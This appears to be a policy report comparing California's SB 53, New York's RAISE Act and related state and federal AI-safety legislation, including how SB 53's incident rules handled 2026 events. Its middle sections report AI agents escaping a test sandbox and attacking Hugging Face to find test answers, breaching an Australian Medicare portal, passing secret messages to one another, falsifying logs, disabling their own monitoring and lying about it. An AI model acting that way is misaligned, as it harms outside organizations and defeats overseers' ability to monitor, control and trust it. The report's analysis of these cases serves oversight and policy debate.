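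Anthropic, at least, later asked for more. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company proposed giving governments the legal authority its 2025 framework had left out.

### The danger of waiting for evidence

In February 2025, four months before the California report appeared, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for evidence can delay rules that society needs. Their examples included the veto message in which Newsom called for regulation based on "empirical evidence and science", and a 2024 article in which 17 researchers argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching measures.

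Casper and colleagues objected mainly that the available evidence is biased toward harms that are easy to measure and have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings. Companies also control much of the evidence about AI. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, but Microsoft never published a report explaining why. They noted that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had also called for more research as a way to postpone regulation.

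They were also suspicious of some of the people making the argument. The article had not disclosed that five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report. These ties are a reason to look closely at any advice to wait, though they do not make the report's conclusions wrong.

Casper and colleagues nevertheless supported disclosure, because they distinguished between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as which models they may release. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to document their tests. A lack of knowledge can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce that knowledge. Casper and colleagues listed 15 process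 measures, of which the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

Critics of regulation might object that disclosure is the first step toward heavier rules. Casper and colleagues argued that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

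The California experts accepted much of this. They cited the paper, recommended policies that generate evidence, and counted predictions and simulations as evidence alongside observed harm. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage. The criticism therefore applies less to their report than to people who demand proof of danger but oppose the disclosures that might supply it. It would also apply to a disclosure law if legislators kept rejecting stronger bills to wait for another year of reports.

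Casper and colleagues also wanted more than the four texts did, including that developers register their most advanced systems with the government, even those they never released, and arrange independent risk assessments. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, as SB 1047 would have allowed. Lawyers often advise companies not to write about dangers, because the documents might be used against them in a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted the law to require the documents and courts to examine them, so that companies could not protect themselves by staying silent and would have a reason to take better precautions. The California report, on which SB 53 drew directly, recommended publishing much of the same information but did not say what role the courts should have.

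## California's SB 53 and what it has produced

After the veto of SB 1047, Scott Wiener introduced a much smaller bill, SB 53, in early 2025. It protected whistleblowers at AI companies and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster he had proposed the year before. Some safety advocates were disappointed that the bill had no reporting or auditing requirements, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May.

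### From whistleblower bill to disclosure law

On 9 July, three weeks after Newsom's experts published their report, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a disclosure bill. His office said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the new provisions drew on the experts' recommendations. Large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and a report on each new model, and tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 2027 the Attorney General could have changed the definition of a large developer. From 2030 independent auditors would have checked whether large developers were keeping their published promises.

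Wiener ended a social media message about the amendments with "No liability." SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to a catastrophe. Under SB 53, the state could seek penalties only for breaches of the bill's own requirements, such as failing to publish a report. People harmed by an AI system could still sue under existing law, and the bill might help them because, as Transformer pointed out, a court could use companies' published safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry.

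The legislature then narrowed the bill further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists 13 ways in which amendments had addressed opponents' concerns. The amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, ended whistleblower protection for contractors, and counted some kinds of incident only if they caused harm. Companies would send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, whereas an earlier version would have made such assessments public. One change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July version to more than 50 in the final text.

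Some of these amendments fit the objection that safety rules concentrate power. The legislature raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, which spared smaller companies the costlier duties. It also removed the Attorney General's authority to redefine who was covered, which MultiState had thought would give that office "a ton of power" over developers. But the objection cannot explain why the legislature removed the audits, since they would have applied only to large developers and removing them did not help start-ups. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

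The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The Senate approved the amended version 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. No senator had voted against the whistleblower bill in May, so even the narrowed disclosure duties lost Wiener some support. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as a way to build public trust while innovation continued.

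### Supporters and opponents

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Encode had supported federal licensing in 2023 and SB 1047 in 2024, so SB 53 was the third and mildest proposal it had backed in three years. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Transformer that some of the bill's industry critics were "just never going to be happy", however much Wiener gave up.

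Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. It would have preferred a federal standard but did not want to wait for Congress to agree on one. The bill resembled the framework Anthropic had proposed in July. It mostly required Anthropic and its main competitors to keep doing what they already did, although the competitors had been uneven in keeping their promises to test their models and publish safety plans.

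On 11 August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to reduce the number of bills. The final law contains a much narrower version of the idea, which lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The law does not treat signing the European code as compliance.

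Meta put its effort into elections, launching a super PAC called Meta California that summer. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, backed another, Leading the Future. Transformer said both aimed to discourage AI regulation in general, so they are weak evidence of what Meta thought of any particular duty in SB 53. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

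Dean Ball, who had criticized SB 1047 and had just left a White House job working on AI policy, put the chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of September at about 75 percent. He doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would make ordinary Americans trust AI companies more, but he added that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". His view was consistent with the transparency proposal he had written with Daniel Kokotajlo a year earlier. SB 53 had therefore won over at least one prominent opponent of SB 1047, though not the trade groups.

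Safety advocates did not regard the law as sufficient. In November 2025, two months after the signing, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* argued that a federal law would need an agency able to change which developers and incidents the law covered, and criticized SB 53 for having no provision for emergencies. These were arguments about what Congress should do, and a group could make them while welcoming the state law. The incidents of 2026 later made ARI's criticisms look prescient.

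### Who must do what

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces in full, defines two classes of company. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Unlike the hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue, a start-up that had raised several billion dollars and trained an equally dangerous model, but had little to sell, would not be a large developer. Newsom's experts had warned about this weakness in rules based on company size.

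SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, how it protects a model's weights, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten, so a company that rarely hires outside assessors can say so and still comply.

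SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially changed one. Smaller developers need only include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all this in the system card they would have published anyway. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

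A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. A large developer must, however, send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are confidential, so if the hypothetical company used its model only for its own research, the state might learn about the model's ability to coach a novice, but the public would not.

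SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

**Incident reports.** A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

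- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such deception

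Only the fourth category covers events that have not yet caused harm. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *What They Are Saying*, called this category a world first and gave the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its safeguards work. The press release also listed major cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of what companies would have to report. The statute is much narrower, since a cyberattack that injured nobody would qualify under the second category only if it did more than $1 billion of damage.

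**Whistleblowers.** Under SB 53, a developer may not punish or gag a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The report can be mistaken, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe it. The term covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing eligibility this way.

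Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.05 percent of that revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid a reportable incident would break the law but face no fine under that clause.

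### What remained of SB 1047

| Provision | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for large developers | Kept |
| CalCompute | A planning body, if funded | A planning body, if funded | Kept |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if the incident raised the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, in most cases only after injury or catastrophe | Weakened |
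| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Weakened |
| Fines | Up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost (30 percent for repeat violations), after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, whether or not there is harm | Smaller, but available earlier |
| Annual audits | From 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Duty of care and ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Dropped |
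| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Injunctions over unsafe models | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Yes | No | Dropped |

The legislature dropped every provision that let someone outside the company judge whether a model was safe enough (bottom half of the table) and kept the provisions about information. SB 53 improves on SB 1047 in a few respects, since it requires regular summaries of internal risks and lets the state fine a company for ignoring its own framework even if nothing has gone wrong.

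That last power depends on how strong the framework is. For its most recent safety index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows such changes as long as a company publishes and justifies them.

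### The Hugging Face attack and the reporting threshold

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) opened an online portal, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where developers and the public can file incident reports. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot see them. Cal OES's first anonymized summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Attorney General must begin publishing a similar summary of whistleblower reports on the same date.

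The first major test came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI had switched off some of its models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its research.

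OpenAI did not have to report this to the state. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported in September. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and there was no sign of damage approaching $1 billion, so three of the four categories plainly did not apply.

The fourth is less clear. The law expressly excludes only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer. KQED reported that this exclusion covered OpenAI's evaluation, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking. In late August an investigation by the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. Falsifying logs looks like deception that undermines monitoring, but reasonable people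 could disagree about whether it demonstrated a materially higher risk of a catastrophe on the law's scale. Snow had given the state's view before the investigators published their findings, but the Office of Emergency Services did not change its position. It told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The office's position is reasonable, and Newsom's experts had also recommended starting with a short list of harms. But the experts also wanted incident reporting to reveal dangers that tests had missed, and an attack by hundreds of agents on another company is evidence of such a danger. A law that requires a report only after injuries occur is poorly suited to giving early warning.

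Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about the reporting duty, because under SB 1047 an incident only had to increase the risk of critical harm. Calvin argued that mandatory audits and extra precautions could have helped prevent such incidents. SB 1047's audits would have begun in 2026, but the ones the legislature cut from SB 53 would not have begun until 2030, too late to help. It is impossible to know whether an auditor would have found the flaws in OpenAI's test environment in time.

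The public learned about the attack mainly from the two companies and from investigators OpenAI chose to admit. METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. An auditor with legal authority would not have had to accept these terms.

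OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but the attack changed its position. In August it said that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Newsom's office replied to critics that the state had always expected to update SB 53 as threats evolved. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law at all.

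### OpenAI's other cases and the Medicare breach

Fortune reported in October that, as of the 16th, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their systems had entered other organizations' computers without permission. Mission Local concluded that SB 53 had not covered the additional incidents known by September. The companies disclosed them voluntarily, which revealed more than the law required but let the companies choose the timing and the amount of detail.

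Australia had reason to object to the timing. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

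SB 53 would not have solved this problem even with a lower threshold. The breach had minor effects and caused no injury or billion-dollar loss, so it did not fit the first three categories. The fourth covers deception of the developer, and unauthorized access to someone else's data is not in itself that. If OpenAI had reported the breach, the report would have gone confidentially to California, which may pass such reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or suitable state agencies. The statute does not mention foreign governments or require a developer to tell the victim.

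Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October come closer to what legislators had in mind. Its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied having done so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Although a model had interfered with monitoring and deceived its developer, OpenAI would have to report this only if it materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would be the first to decide whether it did, and the public would not know if the company filed a report.

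In all these cases, the duty to follow a safety framework may matter more than the duty to report incidents. The framework duty applies to internal use and does not depend on whether anyone was hurt. If OpenAI promised in its framework to contain and monitor experimental models and failed to do so, the state could seek a penalty for that alone. To prove the failure, however, the state would need detailed evidence of what had happened inside the company.

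### The attorney general's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November, and his office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

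The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it kept its experiments under strict control. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is over four times as many cases as OpenAI had published by mid-October, though the two counts may not use the same definition. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

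The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to every kind of business. They also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Under SB 53, the state can only fine a developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public. The lawsuit also asks for an injunction and for abatement, an order to end the nuisance. A judge who agreed could make OpenAI change how it tests its models. SB 53 does not prevent this because it expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

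The allegations still overlap heavily with what SB 53 prohibits. A company that breaks its internal policies may also be breaking its published framework, and false assurances about containment may be misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law could help the state prove such claims because it requires companies to put their promises in writing, but it was less help in finding out what had happened. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

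Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report behind SB 53, told CalMatters (2025) before the law took effect that its results would depend heavily on state enforcement and agency resources. A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report written by a group that included a few of the original report's authors, described SB 53 as a critical first step that should not be the last. It recommended that California build up its capacity for outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Two contributors to these reports have since joined companies that the law covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report, is now at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the 2026 report, is at OpenAI.

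### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

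Whether SB 53 protected the safety researchers depends on facts that the two sides contest. Their role may well have made them covered employees, but that depends on their actual duties. They would also need to have reported a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, not just a general disagreement about OpenAI's priorities.

SB 53 protects disclosures only to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. If an employee told only an outside evaluator such as METR about a danger, SB 53's protection would not apply, even if the danger was real and METR was better able to understand it than any government office. The employees' 2024 open letter had asked companies to provide an anonymous route to an independent expert organization, but the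 legislature did not include one.

Limiting who can receive protected disclosures makes sense because an employee who can share anything with any outsider can also leak trade secrets or security weaknesses. But evaluators like METR already receive confidential information under agreements with the companies, and SB 53 requires developers to disclose how much they rely on such evaluators. The state depends on evaluators to check companies' claims, yet employees who speak candidly to them have less protection than those who call the Attorney General.

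The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had raised the same dangers with their managers. They would first have to show that those reports contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information.

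## New York, Illinois and the fight over state laws

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Like SB 1047, the bill would have banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. By the time it became law in December, the ban was gone and Governor Kathy Hochul had replaced most of the text with language from SB 53.

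### The RAISE Act in the legislature

Assembly Member Alex Bores, a former employee of the software company Palantir, wrote the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores recalled in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that he gave the leading AI companies a draft in about October 2024, shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He complained that companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 safety commitments to the White House.

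Gounardes introduced the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on 27 March 2025. It left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its rule that computing providers check their customers, but it kept much of the rest. A developer that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models would have had to publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to assess its compliance, list any failures and examine its internal controls. The bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation for telling the Attorney General about an unreasonable risk, even if the company was obeying the law.

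The New York State Legislature amended the bill twice in June. The 3 June text replaced fines based on training costs with fixed maximums. The original limit was 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or 15 percent for a repeat violation. The new limits were $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts a company with a single $200 million model would have faced under the original bill. The change favored the biggest spenders. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation would have fallen from $50 million to $10 million.

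That text still included the audits and the whistleblower protection. The next version, which the legislative tracker Open States dates to 9 June, dropped both. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) attributes the removal of the audits to concerns about their cost and effectiveness, and CSIS describes the opposition to them as fierce. Bores said the whistleblower section was dropped because New York's labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct, but CSIS called its removal a missed opportunity.

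The ban on unreasonably risky releases survived both rounds. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary of the final bill, a developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState described the ban more narrowly, as covering models that the developer itself judged too dangerous. Under the bill's wording, the Attorney General could have disputed a developer's favorable assessment of its own model. If the hypothetical company had released its model while its testers disagreed about the safeguards, the state could have argued in court that the remaining risk was unreasonable.

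This let critics raise a version of the concentration objection. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the bill gave the Attorney General extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. This was less power than a licensing agency would have had, because the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge. However, the bill contained no test that a company could have used to determine in advance whether its model was safe enough.

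### Hochul's rewrite

A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. As MultiState explains, the governor signs the original bill, and legislative leaders promise to pass a second one containing the agreed "chapter amendments". The legislature can also wait months before sending the governor a controversial bill, which gives lobbyists more time.

During that time, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Some of the advertisements warned that the bill would hurt start-ups, although few start-ups had reached its threshold of $100 million in training spending.

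The legislature delivered the bill on 9 December, and Hochul proposed her changes the same day. Her version replaced the whole text with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Lapowsky reported the main differences in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Hochul's version removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fine to $1 million, and replaced the threshold based on training costs with SB 53's revenue threshold. It also dropped a clause about distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The sponsors had included that clause to cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

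The rewrite gave the technology industry most of what it had asked for. A representative of Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, had said the group wanted the bill to look more like California's law. In The American Prospect, Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores had held one too, which raised $250,000, and Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Lapowsky's anonymous sources said Hochul had gone further than Tech:NYC wanted. One of them, who was on the losing side, guessed that Hochul was afraid of the super PAC Leading the Future, which had just begun running advertisements against Bores's campaign for Congress.

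The sponsors got some of the bill restored before Hochul signed it on 19 December. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists the 72-hour deadline, a new state office to oversee the law, and tougher wording for safety frameworks. The frameworks must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" its risks, while SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" them. Hochul also agreed to fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

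| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Signed, December 2025, with agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, on evidence of increased risk | Within 72 hours, on evidence of increased risk | Within 72 hours, in most cases only after injury or catastrophe |
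| Maximum fine (repeat violation) | 5 percent of training costs (15 percent) | $10 million ($30 million) | $1 million ($3 million) |
| Registration with the state | No | No | Yes |

### The duties that take effect in January 2027

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. As in California, large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but New York's oversight office must approve any schedule other than every three months.

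The 72-hour deadline for incident reports runs from when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't wait until it has finished investigating to report. But the amendments also adopted SB 53's definition of an incident, so developers must report fewer events than under the bill the legislature passed. That bill had covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified. Whether it would qualify under the final law is uncertain, as it is under California's.

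New York went beyond California by requiring registration. Under the amendments published by the New York State Legislature, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the oversight office's costs. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. The office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file, but it has no authority to judge whether a model is safe enough to operate. Sam Altman had offered senators "licensing or registration" in 2023, and New York chose registration, the weaker of the two. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* that the state had opened registration by November 2026.

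The office can also make rules, and may consider requiring more reports or publications if they would improve safety and transparency. The final law therefore removed the Attorney General's power to challenge a risky release but gave other officials some discretion over disclosure, which is inconsistent if the amendments were a response to fears of state power.

### The moratorium and the executive order

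While New York's legislature was debating the RAISE Act, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans had put into President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted or regulated AI models and systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's version, released on 5 June, linked the moratorium to $500 million of new broadband funding, as reported in Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

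The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and Trump's technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Microsoft had endorsed federal licensing two years earlier, but the moratorium would have blocked state rules without creating federal ones.

Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about its effect on state laws protecting children's online safety and privacy. She negotiated a compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some of those laws, but then abandoned the compromise. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

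The vote is poor evidence of support for regulating frontier models, because the allies who helped safety advocates win mostly cared about other issues. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, for example, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles.

The moratorium would have threatened disclosure laws as much as laws imposing a duty of care, so advocates who disagreed about audits or release bans now shared an interest in preserving states' authority to pass either kind of law. Bores and Gounardes, whose bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision, joined other state lawmakers in a letter urging Congress not to block state AI laws.

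Pressure on state AI laws soon returned. CSIS notes that the White House's AI Action Plan, also published in July, recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds. Supporters of a moratorium then failed to get one into the annual defense bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

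The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directed officials to draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws. The law firm Moore & Van Allen lists the subjects the legislation would leave to the states, including child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI. The list does not mention catastrophic risk. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and raised the possibility of withholding federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

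### Whether the threat favored modest laws

A governor who feared federal preemption had a reason to copy California's SB 53. Supporters of preemption usually argue that companies cannot cope with a patchwork of state rules, and that argument is weaker when two large states have nearly the same rule. Hochul said New York's law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind, as quoted in eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Tech:NYC (2025) likewise praised her for reducing the patchwork. SB 53 was also a possible model for a national standard, so copying it gave New York a law that Congress might later accept.

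The evidence about advocates is weaker. When Bores told Transformer that a federal law would be best but that "the optimal version is one that exists", he was explaining why a state should act before Congress, and he was still defending the stronger bill. On 15 December 2025, after Hochul had proposed her rewrite, The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, urged her in *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025) to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. Five days later the group called the weaker law a key victory (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Advocacy groups often celebrate what they can get, so this looks much more like a tactical retreat than a change of belief.

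The timing also counts against preemption as the main cause. New York's legislature passed the release ban in June, while the moratorium was still in the U.S. Senate's bill. State legislators had just dropped the audits, but reportedly because of concerns about cost and effectiveness. In California, Wiener expanded SB 53 eight days after the moratorium's defeat, which could mean that the threat had been holding him back, but his amendments also followed the June report by Newsom's experts. California's legislature cut SB 53's audits in September, when no moratorium was close to passing.

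Hochul proposed her rewrite two days before Trump signed the executive order, though he had announced that week that he would sign one. The threat of an order may have made California's text more attractive to her, but the lobbying and the super PAC's advertisements would also have pushed her toward it. Dayen argued that state and federal lobbying worked together, since companies that could weaken state bills had less need for Washington to block them.

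Keeping state laws modest did little to protect them from federal preemption. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, and the Future of Privacy Forum concluded that it would probably affect the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws most. New York's concessions did not make its law safer from preemption than Illinois's, which included audits.

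### Illinois's audit requirement

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, seven months after the executive order. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

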